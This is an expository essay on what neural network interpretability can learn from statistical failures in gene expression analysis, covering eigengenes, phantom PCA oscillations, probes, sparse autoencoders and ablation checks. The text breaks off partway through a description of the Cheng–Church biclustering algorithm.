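# What neural network interpretability can learn from the statistical failures of gene expression analysis

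## Gene expression tables and network activation tables

Gene expression analysis studies which genes are active in a tissue, and how strongly, usually for thousands of genes at once. Neural network interpretability studies what goes on inside trained networks such as language models. In both fields, the raw data form a large table of numbers, which researchers search by algorithm for components: directions, clusters or other patterns that seem to correspond to something real. Biologists began doing this on a large scale in the late 1990s, and many of their published findings did not hold up in new data. Interpretability researchers now run similar searches on tables from networks, sometimes with the same mathematical tools.

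### How biologists measure expression

A gene is a stretch of DNA. To use a gene, a cell copies it into messenger RNA, a short-lived molecule that carries the instructions for building a protein. Nearly all cells in a body hold the same DNA, so a liver cell differs from a neuron largely in which genes it copies and how often. A gene's expression is the amount of RNA the cell makes from it. Lowe, Shirley and colleagues recount in *Transcriptomics technologies* (2017) that the first attempt to catalogue part of the RNA in human cells, in 1991, yielded 609 sequences from the brain.

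Microarrays, first described in 1995, made it possible to measure the expression of thousands of genes at once. A microarray is a small glass surface that carries short strands of DNA at known positions, each matching one gene. Biologists call these strands probes, a word that means something else in interpretability. Researchers extract RNA from a sample, label it with a fluorescent dye and wash it over the surface. The RNA sticks to the strands that match it, and the brightness of each spot indicates how much RNA from that gene the sample contained. The method measures only the genes included on the array, and bright spots saturate, which limits the measurable range to a factor of about 1,000 to 10,000.

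RNA sequencing, or RNA-seq, measures gene expression by counting RNA fragments instead of measuring brightness. The laboratory breaks the RNA into fragments, copies them into DNA and reads typically around 100 letters of each one. Software then finds where in the genome each fragment came from, and a gene's read count is the number of fragments that came from it. RNA-seq can measure expression levels that differ by a factor of more than 100,000, and it doesn't require a list of genes beforehand. According to Lowe and colleagues, the earliest RNA-seq work dates from 2006 and the method overtook microarrays in 2015.

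A gene's raw count also depends on how many fragments the machine read in total. If the machine reads twice as many fragments from a sample, every gene's count roughly doubles, so analysts rescale the counts. *Modeling and analysis of RNA-seq data* (Li and Li, 2018) gives the expected count of a gene in a sample as the product $s\,\theta$, where $s$ is a size factor for the sample and $\theta$ is the gene's true expression level under the given condition.

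Most RNA-seq is "bulk", meaning that the laboratory pools thousands of cells and measures their average gene expression. *Designing RNA sequencing experiments* (Antoszewski, Chmielewska and colleagues, 2025) explains that this average can change because the mix of cells changed, for instance when inflammatory cells enter a tissue, even if no cell type changed its behaviour. Single-cell RNA-seq avoids this problem by tagging each cell's RNA with a barcode unique to that cell. One experiment can cover tens of thousands of cells, but each cell holds so little RNA that some active genes go undetected.

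The result in every case is an expression matrix, a table with a row for each gene and a column for each sample. It usually has far more rows than columns, because one array or sequencing run covers all the genes at once. Measuring an extra gene costs almost nothing, while an extra sample requires another run and often another patient. *Correcting for experiment-specific variability in expression compendia can remove underlying signals* reports a median of 12 samples across 15,440 public experiments on human material. The 42 microarray datasets in *Toward a gold standard for benchmarking gene set enrichment analysis* range from 4 patients and 4 controls to 91 patients and 62 controls. Small samples remain common even though sequencing has become cheaper. Degen and Medo (2025), in *Replicability of bulk RNA-Seq differential expression and enrichment analysis results*, cite a survey in which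 about half of 100 randomly chosen human RNA-seq experiments had six or fewer replicates per condition. They attribute this to money and the effort of recruiting patients, especially for rare diseases.

### Null hypotheses and p-values

With so few samples, a gene can look more active in tumours than in healthy tissue by chance. To judge whether this has happened, statisticians first describe what the data would look like if the claimed effect were absent, a description called the null hypothesis. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed.

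Suppose a gene's expression is 8.1, 8.4, 9.0 and 9.3 in four tumours and 6.2, 6.9, 7.3 and 7.6 in four healthy samples, so the averages differ by 1.7. If the gene had nothing to do with the disease (the null hypothesis), any four of the eight samples would be equally likely to carry the label "tumour". There are 70 ways to pick four out of eight. Only the real labelling and its reverse, which puts "tumour" on the four lowest values, give a difference as large as 1.7 in either direction. The p-value is therefore 2/70, or about 0.03, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05. This is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, which would also depend on how plausible a link between the gene and the disease was to begin with.

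The calculation assumes that all 70 labellings were equally likely, and this fails if the samples are not independent. Suppose the four tumour samples were pieces of a single patient's tumour and the four healthy samples were pieces of tissue from one other person. All four samples from a person must then share a label, so only two arrangements are possible. Both give a difference of 1.7, so the p-value is 1. There are only two independent observations, and counting them as eight is a mistake that statisticians call pseudoreplication.

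RNA-seq software seldom shuffles labels. Li and Li describe the usual method, which assumes a probability distribution for the read counts and tests the null hypothesis that $\theta$ is equal in the two conditions. The software works out how a test statistic would vary under that hypothesis and uses this to convert the observed value into a p-value. It repeats this for tens of thousands of genes, then corrects for the number of tests, often by controlling the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among all findings reported.

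### How researchers collect activations

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes probabilities for the next token. The network is a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activations. Each place in the list is a unit. In Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta, each list has 4,096 units, according to *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark for interpretability methods. A token's activations also depend on the text before it, so "bank" has different activations after "river" than after "savings".

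To build an activation matrix, a researcher chooses a model, a body of text and a layer, runs the text through the model and saves the list of activations at each token of interest. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) did this for three models with film-review sentences, text messages and general-knowledge questions. It used activations from four depths in each network and four positions: the last input token and the 5th, 10th and 20th generated tokens. A different layer or position gives a different table, much as a different tissue does in biology. For one layer of Llama2-7B, a million tokens give a matrix of 4,096 rows and a million columns, or about four billion entries.

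### Probes, sparse autoencoders and ablation

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property from activations, for instance whether a film review is favourable. The commonest kind is logistic regression. For an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$, it computes

$$P(\text{favourable}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b)}}$$

where training sets the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ from labelled examples. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe's output depends only on how far $\mathbf{x}$ lies along it. Khatri's probes, some of them small neural networks, classified 74–87% of unseen review sentences correctly and 91–99% of text messages as spam or not spam.

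A probe needs labels, so it can only find properties that a researcher already had in mind. Other methods search the activation matrix without labels. Older ones, such as principal component analysis, cannot return more directions than the layer has units. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that many researchers suspect this is too few. According to the "superposition" hypothesis, a network can represent more properties than it has units, as long as each property is rarely present. Single units would then respond to several unrelated things, as they often seem to.

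The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a response to that suspicion. It is a small network that researchers train to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. For a layer with $n$ units and a dictionary of $m$ entries, with $m$ usually much larger than $n$, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the encoder and decoder in matrix form. Written out for one dictionary entry $j$ at a time, the encoder is

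$$f_j(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{e}_j\cdot\mathbf{x} + b_j), \qquad j = 1,\dots,m$$

and the decoder is

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} f_j(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

The encoder turns $n$ activations into $m$ numbers, which together form the vector $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$. The function $\sigma$ is typically ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector. Each dictionary entry, or SAE latent, thus has an activation on every input, $f_j(\mathbf{x})$, and a fixed direction, $\mathbf{d}_j$. The rebuilt vector $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its latent's activation, plus a constant vector $\mathbf{c}$. Training sets $\mathbf{c}$ and every $\mathbf{e}_j$, $b_j$ and $\mathbf{d}_j$. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early application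 to language models, training minimised a loss of two parts, here with $\lambda$ for the weight of the second:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second adds up the sizes of the latents' activations, which pushes most of them to zero. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active latents per token and a worse reconstruction. The loss does not measure whether the latents are meaningful, but researchers hope that a sparse description will also be intelligible.

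Later variants enforce sparsity more directly. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the largest activations and discards the rest. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) mainly uses an SAE that works on layer 7 of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, and keeps 64 of 16,384 latents for each token. The reconstruction is never exact, and the error can make the model considerably worse at predicting text. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the output of an SAE with 16 million latents, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computation.

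Running an SAE over an activation matrix gives a second table, latents by tokens, which is the starting point for much current work. Neither a probe nor an SAE establishes whether the network uses a given component. To test this, researchers use ablation, which means removing the component while the network runs and seeing how the output changes. To ablate a unit, they set it to zero or to its average value. To ablate an SAE latent, they can subtract its contribution, replacing $\mathbf{x}$ with $\mathbf{x} - f_j(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_j$, and run the later layers on the result. A related technique, patching, swaps in a value from another input. For example, researchers can take activations from "the capital of Italy is", insert them into a run on "the capital of France is", and look for the places where the swap changes "Paris" to "Rome".

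### The two tables side by side

| | Expression matrix | Activation matrix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Row | A gene | A unit of one layer, or an SAE latent |
| Column | A tissue sample or a single cell | A token in its context |
| Usual size | Thousands of genes; from under ten to a few hundred samples (far more in single-cell work) | Thousands of units, or up to millions of latents; as many tokens as the researcher cares to run |
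| Sources of noise | Sample handling, RNA chemistry, the instrument | Rounding |
| Independent samples | People or animals | Documents, roughly |
| Repeating a measurement | While stored material lasts | At any time, on the same network |
| Altering the system | In cells and laboratory animals, with effort | Any unit or weight, at little cost |

More of the unwanted variation in expression data arises before measurement than during it. Lowe and colleagues put technical reproducibility above 99% for both microarrays and RNA-seq, but RNA can degrade before it is measured, and one biopsy can contain more blood than another. Patients with the same diagnosis also differ from one another.

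Activations have no such history, and their measurement noise comes from rounding. A graphics processor can add numbers in a different order when it handles a different number of texts together, and this changes the rounding. Khatri measured the effect on fixed input text. In 32-bit arithmetic, changing the number of texts left at least 99.9% of the activation vectors identical to the last bit in two of the three models, and differences in the third were under a millionth. In bfloat16, a coarser 16-bit format, the vectors moved by roughly 1% of their length or less. Rounding can matter more when the model writes its own text, because a small difference can change which token it chooses. In bfloat16, a quarter of the paired runs had diverged by the 20th token. Even exact measurements cover only the chosen texts, so measuring a unit on film reviews doesn't establish how it behaves on legal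 contracts.

Interpretability researchers also have better access to what they study. Chris Olah's *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists what makes interpretability easier than neuroscience, and most of these advantages also hold over gene expression studies. Researchers can record every neuron on as many inputs as they like, read every connection weight, and switch neurons off. They and their colleagues elsewhere can return to exactly the same neurons later. Biologists can disable a gene in a cell culture or a mouse, but not in the patients whose tumours they profiled. They also have no counterpart to a randomised network, which has the same architecture but random numbers in place of some or all of the learned weights. Interpretability researchers can also repeat a whole analysis many times. Gerasimov and colleagues, for example, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer, each from a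 different random start.

Columns are easy to add to an activation table, but a probe needs labelled examples, which can be scarce. TruthfulQA, the set of general-knowledge questions that Khatri used, has 817, far fewer than the 4,096 units in a layer of Llama2-7B. The resulting table is long and narrow, like an expression matrix. More columns also don't add more networks, so running more text through GPT-2 gives evidence only about GPT-2.

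The tokens of a document also depend on one another. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) reconstructed each token's activation vector from those of earlier tokens, and 500 earlier tokens explained up to 80% of the variance. In a layer of 4,096 units, 500 arbitrary directions would explain about an eighth of a random vector's variance, so geometry alone doesn't account for most of this result. SAE latents show the same dependence. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that after a latent becomes active, the signal along its direction persists in the tokens that follow. However, the SAE loss above treats each token separately.

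A standard formula from survey statistics gives a feel for the cost. If $N$ tokens come from documents of $m$ tokens each, and a quantity has correlation $\rho$ between tokens of the same document, then an average over all of them is about as precise as one over

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent tokens. A thousand documents of 500 tokens make 500,000 columns. With a correlation of only 0.1, they are worth about 9,800. Ten times as many tokens from each of the same thousand documents would raise that figure to just under 10,000, while ten times as many documents would raise it to 98,000.

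## Eigengenes and principal components

Tables of this size are too large to read row by row, so researchers in both fields often begin by looking for a few patterns that account for most of the variation. The standard tools are singular value decomposition (SVD) and the closely related principal component analysis (PCA). *Singular value decomposition for genome-wide expression data processing and modeling* (Alter, Brown and Botstein, 2000) applied SVD to yeast gene expression and found two waves, which it identified with the cell cycle, the series of stages in which a cell grows and divides. Later work showed that the method can also produce waves from data in which nothing oscillates. Interpretability researchers have now found circles, spirals and waves in the activations of language models, and they face the same question of whether these shapes come from the model or from the method.

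### The decomposition

Take an expression matrix $X$ with $N$ genes and $M$ samples. SVD writes it as a product of three matrices, $X = U\,\Sigma\,V^{\mathsf T}$, where $\Sigma$ is zero except on its diagonal. For a single entry, this means

$$X_{nm} = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \varepsilon_l\,u_{nl}\,v_{ml}, \qquad L = \min(N, M)$$

The numbers $v_{1l},\dots,v_{Ml}$ form an eigengene, which has one value per sample, like the profile of a real gene. The numbers $u_{1l},\dots,u_{Nl}$, one per gene, give the weight of that eigengene in each gene's profile. Alter and colleagues call this second list an eigenarray. The singular value $\varepsilon_l$ gives the strength of the pattern in the whole table. Every gene's profile is therefore a weighted sum of eigengenes, which all have length one and are at right angles to one another.

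The share of the table that belongs to component $l$ is

$$p_l = \frac{\varepsilon_l^2}{\sum_{k}\varepsilon_k^2}$$

If all genes followed one pattern, some more strongly than others, $p_1$ would be 1. To filter out a component, Alter and colleagues set $\varepsilon_l$ to zero and multiply the matrices back together, which subtracts $\varepsilon_l\,u_{nl}\,v_{ml}$ from every entry. All the genes and samples stay in the table.

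The eigengenes are unique, apart from their sign, as long as the singular values differ. If $\varepsilon_1 = \varepsilon_2$, one can replace the first two eigengenes by

$$\mathbf{v}_1' = \cos\theta\,\mathbf{v}_1 + \sin\theta\,\mathbf{v}_2, \qquad \mathbf{v}_2' = -\sin\theta\,\mathbf{v}_1 + \cos\theta\,\mathbf{v}_2$$

and turn the two eigenarrays by the same angle. The components then add up to exactly the same table, whatever $\theta$ is. The data determine the plane that the two eigengenes span, but not the axes within it. If the singular values are merely close, SVD does return a definite pair of axes, but a little noise can turn them a long way. Alter and colleagues treated similar singular values as equal and then chose a rotation that made the data easier to interpret. SAEs have a related difficulty: Gerasimov and colleagues found subspaces more reproducible than single latents, and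 Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that the recurring features of transcoders, a similar kind of dictionary, are largely those that line up with single neurons.

PCA subtracts each row's average and then applies SVD. If $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the vector of row averages, SVD alone finds the main directions of $\frac{1}{M}XX^{\mathsf T}$, and PCA finds those of $\frac{1}{M}XX^{\mathsf T} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}\bar{\mathbf{x}}^{\mathsf T}$. *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training* (2026) describes this difference for the path of a network's weights during training, where subtracting the average would remove the overall drift.

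### The yeast experiment

Alter and colleagues analysed data from Spellman and colleagues, who had grown a yeast culture whose cells moved through the cell cycle roughly in step. Spellman's group measured expression every 30 minutes for 390 minutes, about one full cycle. The analysis covered 5,981 genes at 14 time points. Each entry was the ratio of a gene's expression at that time point to its expression in an ordinary culture, where cells are spread across all stages of the cycle.

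The first eigengene barely changed over time and held more than 90% of the total sum of squares. Alter and colleagues interpreted it as a steady state of expression plus constant experimental effects. SVD doesn't subtract averages, so a constant level can account for a share this large. If ratios scatter around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, their mean square is 1.09, and the constant level makes up 92% of that. PCA subtracts averages first, which would have removed most of this component.

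The next three eigengenes oscillated, but accounted for only about 3%, 1% and 0.5% of the overall expression. To study them, Alter and colleagues filtered out the first eigengene and rescaled the table so that all genes had roughly the same variance. In the rescaled table, two eigengenes accounted for about 20% each. One fitted a sine and the other a cosine, both with a period of 390 minutes. Alter and colleagues interpreted the pair as representing the cell cycle.

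Under Alter and colleagues' rule, an eigengene represents a biological process when its pattern across the samples is "biologically interpretable". The functions of the genes that follow the pattern can then support the interpretation. Here, both the samples and the genes supported it. Sorting the time points by their angle in the plane of the two eigenarrays gave roughly the order of the cell-cycle stages. Of the 784 genes that Spellman and colleagues had classified as regulated by the cell cycle, 641 had more than 25% of their normalised expression in the plane of the two eigengenes.

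The timing of the waves is less certain than the plane. Rotating a sine and a cosine within their plane only shifts them in time, since $\cos\theta\sin\omega t + \sin\theta\cos\omega t = \sin(\omega t+\theta)$. Alter and colleagues interpreted the phase of their waves as a 30-minute delay between the start of the experiment and the G1 stage. Because the two shares are so close, noise could have produced a different delay.

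### Waves from data that do not oscillate

In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), Shinn showed that PCA can produce waves from data that contain no oscillation. This happens if the data are smooth in time or space, or if they consist of shifted copies of one signal. In *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best* (2023), a commentary on Shinn's paper, Dyer and Kording point out that a version of the effect was already known from photographs, whose principal components are also waves. They warn that very different datasets can have similar components, so a component is weak evidence of what produced it.

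The effect follows from the covariances. PCA of a time series depends only on how each pair of time points varies together across genes. Suppose that genes drift slowly and that no moment in the experiment is special. The covariance between times $s$ and $t$ then depends only on the gap between them, so we can write it as $c(s-t)$. If the time points form a ring, any wave that fits around the ring a whole number of times satisfies

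$$\sum_t c(s-t)\cos(\omega t) = \lambda(\omega)\cos(\omega s), \qquad \lambda(\omega) = \sum_d c(d)\cos(\omega d)$$

and the same equation holds for the sine. The waves are therefore the principal components, and $\lambda(\omega)$ gives the variance of each. When $c$ falls off gradually with the gap, slow waves have the most variance and come first. A sine and a cosine of the same frequency have equal variance, so they come as a pair that can rotate freely. No single gene has to oscillate for any of this to happen.

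A real experiment has a beginning and an end, which changes the waves somewhat. Suppose each gene follows a random walk, moving up or down by a random amount at every step. Over a long walk, the components are cosines with half a cycle, one cycle, one and a half cycles and so on, and the first three explain about 61%, 15% and 7% of the variance. Although every gene moves at random, plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola.

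In a blog post, Konstantin (2012) simulated shifted signals by making a list of 50 random values, each repeated five times, and shifting 1,000 copies of the list by random amounts. PCA of the copies gives a sine and a cosine. Splitting the data in half would not expose the problem, because both halves have the same covariances and give the same waves.

This weakens the yeast result considerably. The experiment lasted about one cell cycle, so the cell cycle and a slow drift would both appear as roughly one wave over the whole experiment. The order of the time points adds little evidence, because a sine and a cosine of time will put the points of any time series in order.

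The 641 genes are also weaker evidence than they seem. Once the constant level is removed, a gene's profile has 13 free dimensions. A gene that varied purely at random would have a $0.75^{5.5}$, or about 21%, chance of having more than 25% of its variation in a given plane. The observed 82% is far higher, but a smooth gene would also pass more often than a random one. The right comparison is with the other 5,197 genes, but Alter and colleagues give no rate for them in the main text. Their other figures suggest it was high. The plane held more than 40% of all normalised expression, while the 784 cell-cycle genes make up only 13% of the genes. Since all genes had roughly the same variance, at least about two thirds of the expression in the plane must have come from genes that Spellman and colleagues had not classified as cell-cycle genes. Perhaps many more genes follow the cycle than they had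 recognised, or perhaps much of the culture was slowly changing for some other reason, such as recovery from the procedure used to synchronise the cells.

The two yeast waves had the same period, which does favour the cell cycle as the explanation, because the leading waves in drifting data with a beginning and an end usually differ in frequency, as they do for the random walk. But 14 noisy points don't give a precise estimate of either period.

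A second yeast experiment in the same paper is much more convincing. It covered about two cell cycles, with measurements every 7 minutes for 119 minutes. Alter and colleagues added four samples from yeast in which experimenters had overactivated one of two genes that drive the cycle, *CLN3* or *CLB2*. After normalisation and rotation, three eigengenes each held about 20% of the variance. One fitted a single wave over the whole period, as a slow drift would. The other two fitted a sine and a cosine with a period of 66 minutes. In smooth data without a rhythm, these faster waves would normally hold less variance than the slowest ones. One of the two was also high in the samples with overactive *CLN3* and low in those with overactive *CLB2*, which fits the stages at which these genes act. There were only two such samples for each gene, and they were part of the table that Alter and colleagues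 decomposed and rotated. Even so, this experiment gives good reason to think that the method can find the cell cycle, which the 390-minute series alone could not have established.

### Module eigengenes

An eigengene can also summarise one group of genes instead of the whole table. Langfelder and Horvath (2007), in *Eigengene networks for studying the relationships between co-expression modules*, start from modules, which they find by clustering genes with correlated expression. They standardise each gene in a module to mean zero and variance one and take the first eigengene of this smaller table. Standardising removes the constant level that dominated the yeast analysis. The result is a single profile across samples, the module eigengene $\mathbf{v}$, and a gene's membership in the module is its correlation with that profile:

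$$k_i = \mathrm{cor}(\mathbf{x}_i, \mathbf{v})$$

Horvath and Dong (2008), in *Geometric Interpretation of Gene Coexpression Network Analysis*, explain that the correlation between two profiles with mean zero is the cosine of the angle between them. A membership of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees. So membership is a matter of degree, and a gene can be close to several eigengenes at once. Horvath and Dong also show that a gene's connectivity within a module, the sum of its link strengths to the other members, measures much the same thing as membership.

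A module's genes show some membership even when they are unrelated, because the eigengene is a weighted sum of those same genes. The average of $k_i^2$ over the module is exactly $p_1$, the first component's share of the variance, which is never zero. Random matrix theory suggests that for 40 unrelated genes measured in 12 samples, typical memberships would be around 0.45 in absolute value. They would be higher still if the genes had been picked because they correlated in those samples. A gene's membership is more informative when the eigengene comes from other samples.

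Langfelder and Horvath also compared modules with one another, using brain samples from humans and chimpanzees. They found seven shared modules of 40 to 884 genes and calculated how similar the correlations between the modules' eigengenes were in the two species. The similarity was 0.93, calculated as one minus half the average absolute difference between corresponding correlations. This shouldn't be judged against zero, because the measure would average 0.67 if the correlations in the two species were independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1. The modules fell into three groups, whose genes tended to differ in expression in the caudate nucleus, the cerebellum and the cortex. The eigengenes therefore partly reflect which brain region a sample came from.

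How strongly a module's genes correlate can also depend on the tissue. Horvath and Dong looked at 498 genes related to body weight in mice. In females, the average absolute correlation between pairs of these genes was 0.39 in liver and 0.23 in fat, so a single eigengene would describe the group better in liver.

### Vector length and position in activations

PCA is equally easy to run on an activation matrix. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it as fast, stable and scalable, but notes two limits. PCA ranks directions by variance, which need not match their importance in the network's computation, and it forces them to be at right angles, although the properties a network represents can overlap. In the benchmarks the review cites, PCA did worse than most other methods, including SAEs, at detecting concepts and steering a model's output, but it sometimes beat SAEs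 at locating where a model handles a particular variable.

As in the yeast data, the leading component can be uninteresting. In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) gave Google's open model Gemma 3 4B 85 statements, some coherent and others contradictory or paradoxical, and recorded the activations at the last token. At layer 12, the first principal component accounted for 92.2% of the variance, and its correlation with the length of the activation vector was 0.99995. When Lee scaled all vectors to the same length, the first component's share fell to 26.1%.

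Lee had already subtracted the averages, so the cause differs from that in the yeast analysis. If all vectors point in roughly the same direction but some are much longer than others, subtracting the averages doesn't remove the differences in length, which can outweigh all other variation. The useful information can then be in components with little variance. The four kinds of statement didn't form separate clusters in Lee's plots, yet a probe distinguished coherent statements from the rest with a balanced accuracy of 0.69 at layer 12 and 0.79 at layer 18, where 0.5 is chance.

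Components can also track a token's position in the text. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to its input. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) mention these vectors as one of the earliest known cases of a rippled helix in a language model. Neighbouring positions have similar vectors, so we should expect waves here even before the model processes any words.

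Plots of how activations change from layer to layer call for similar caution. In many networks, each layer adds its output to a running total, so a token's activations trace a path through the layers. The LessWrong essay *the purposeful drunkard* points out that if this path looks like a random walk, the researcher has found no pattern in how the layers process the data. PCA will still draw the path as a smooth curve, for the reasons given above.

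### Curves for months, numbers and character counts

Language models often place the months in a circle and the years of history along a curve. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces these shapes to the statistics of text. How often two months appear near each other depends mainly on how many months apart they are. The same kind of dependence, on distance in time rather than on the calendar, produced the waves in drifting gene data.

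They first studied word embeddings, simple models that assign one vector to each word and learn only from how often words occur together. In such a model, the principal components of the vectors match the main patterns in the table of co-occurrences. If co-occurrence depends only on distance, these patterns are waves. Karkada and colleagues found that it falls off roughly exponentially with distance. For words evenly spaced around a cycle, they derived the amplitude of the $n$th wave as

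$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2 k_n^2}}, \qquad k_n = \pi n$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly co-occurrence falls off. The slowest wave is the largest, so a plot of the first two components is a circle. For a sequence with two ends, such as the years, they derived a rippled curve instead. Both predictions agreed well with word embeddings and with the activations of large language models. The shapes largely survived even when the researchers removed every sentence that mentioned two months.

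These circles are not quite phantoms like those of the random walk, because the vectors for the months really do lie in a ring. But word embeddings have the same ring and do no calendar arithmetic, so finding it in a language model is no evidence that the model calculates with it. A probe that reads off the year is also weak evidence, because Karkada and colleagues show that linear decoding follows from the same symmetry.

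In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) examined the input vectors for the integers 0 to 999 in several families of open models. In most of them, the principal components of these vectors were wave-like. A probe built from sines and cosines identified numbers it had not seen in training with nearly perfect accuracy, while a probe that assumed a straight line did worse. The exception was OLMo 2 32B, whose number vectors hardly resembled waves. It still got only 0.05% of additions wrong, so a model can evidently add well without wave-like vectors.

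Character counts are a more demanding case, because the count is not a property of any single token. Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width, which requires tracking how many characters the current line already contains. The researchers averaged the activations after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on the 150 averages. Six components captured 95% of the variance, and the averages formed a helix-like curve in the first three. The 95% covers only variance between the averages, so it excludes variation between tokens with the same count.

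*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar helix in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Three components held 96.8% of the variance between averages, but an ideal helix fitted to the individual tokens accounted for only 69% of the variance.

### Checks that separate a computed curve from an artefact

The simplest check is to shuffle the order. When Kadlčík and colleagues randomly reassigned the number vectors and retrained their probe, its accuracy dropped to zero. It was also zero on random vectors, so the probe had not succeeded merely by being flexible. But shuffling destroys smoothness along with everything else, so a random walk would pass this test as easily as a real oscillation. The test therefore shows that the order matters but doesn't establish that the waves have a function.

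A stricter check runs the same analysis on smooth surrogate data, which are artificial vectors that change gradually with the count or date but have no built-in rhythm. The surrogates must not copy the real data's covariances exactly, because PCA depends only on covariances and would return the same components. Their covariances can instead follow a simple rule such as exponential decay, with the rate fitted to the real data. If the real data have much more variance at some frequency than the surrogates do, smoothness alone can't explain it. The two-cycle yeast data would be a good candidate for this test.

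The theory of Karkada and colleagues provides such a comparison for months and years, because it reproduces the observed shapes without assuming any computation. Gurnee and colleagues similarly produced ripples like those in the character-count curve by taking points on a circle, making each similar only to its neighbours, and squeezing them into five dimensions. They argue that ripples are an efficient way to keep many values distinct in few dimensions. That may well be right, but it means the curve's shape can't establish what the model does with it.

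For that, researchers have to intervene. Gurnee and colleagues removed the leading components of the count curve from the running model. Predictions became much worse when the next token was a line break and changed little otherwise. For comparison, they also removed a random subspace of the same size. They then changed the count itself in a prompt where the line had reached 42 characters and the model had to predict whether "aluminum" would still fit. They subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for a different one, which changed whether the model broke the line. Altering only the six-dimensional subspace was enough to produce this change.

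Todd and colleagues got a similar result in Llama, where removing three components sharply increased line-break errors and removing three random directions did almost nothing. But random directions are a weak control. Three out of 4,096 contain less than 0.1% of the variance on average, so removing them hardly disturbs the model. Directions with as much variance as the helix would be a fairer control. The specific effect on line breaks in Claude and the successful change of count are stronger evidence, because general damage to the model would not produce them.

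The number waves have passed a smaller test of this kind. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the probe decoded 0, 4, 977 and 999 incorrectly. When Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted the vectors of these four numbers to fit the pattern of the others, the model's error rate fell from 17.6% to 13.0% on additions involving them, and from 8.5% to 7.7% on multiplications.

Even when a model uses a curve, the curve may be only part of the mechanism. Todd and colleagues trained Llama to make its helix more regular, without training it on the line breaks, and its average error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. But when they copied just the improved helix into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9, so most of the benefit came from other changes the training had caused.

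Questions such as "What month is four months after June?" gave a similar result. Feucht and colleagues had earlier found that Llama answers them with the mechanism it uses for ordinary addition, which includes waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10, rather than with a circle of twelve months. When Todd and colleagues copied sharper versions of these waves into the original model, its accuracy rose from 36.3% to 37.3%, about the same as with a random subspace. They recovered most of the improvement from training by copying the 16 directions in which the trained and original models differed most.

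## Clusters and biclusters

An eigengene has a value in every sample, so it suits patterns that run through the whole table. Many biological processes appear in only part of it. Yeast cells, for instance, activate some genes only under heat or starvation. Biologists looking for genes that work together have mostly used clustering, which groups genes with similar profiles. Biclustering also selects the samples in which those genes behave alike. Most of these algorithms return groups even from a table of random numbers, so the groups need a separate test of whether they are real.

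### Patterns confined to some samples

Ordinary clustering compares genes over all samples, which dilutes a pattern that exists in only a few. Suppose two genes rise and fall exactly together in 10 samples and independently in 90 others, with the same mean and variance throughout. Their correlation over all 100 samples is about 0.1. Two unrelated genes would show a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about a third of the time, so it is too weak for a clustering algorithm to group the pair reliably. Most clustering algorithms also assign each gene to exactly one group, although many genes take part in several processes.

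A bicluster is a subset of rows and columns that show a common pattern. Biclusters can overlap, and some genes and samples may belong to none. A biclustering algorithm could in principle find the two genes along with the 10 samples that connect them. But there are about 17 trillion ways to pick 10 samples out of 100, and for almost any two unrelated genes, some of these choices will give a correlation close to 1.

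### The Cheng–Church algorithm

Yizong Cheng and George Church introduced biclustering to gene expression analysis in 2000. Their algorithm looks for genes that may differ in average level but rise and fall by the same amounts. Let $a_{ij}$ be the expression of gene $i$ in sample $j$. In a block with rows $I$ and columns $J$, each entry has a residue

$$r_{ij} = a_{ij} - a_{iJ} - a_{Ij} + a_{IJ}$$

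where $a_{iJ}$ is the average of the entry's row within the block, $a_{Ij}$ the average of its column and $a_{IJ}$ the average of the whole block. The score of the block is the mean squared residue:

$$H(I,J) = \frac{1}{|I|\,|J|}\sum_{i\in I,\;j\in J} r_{ij}^2$$

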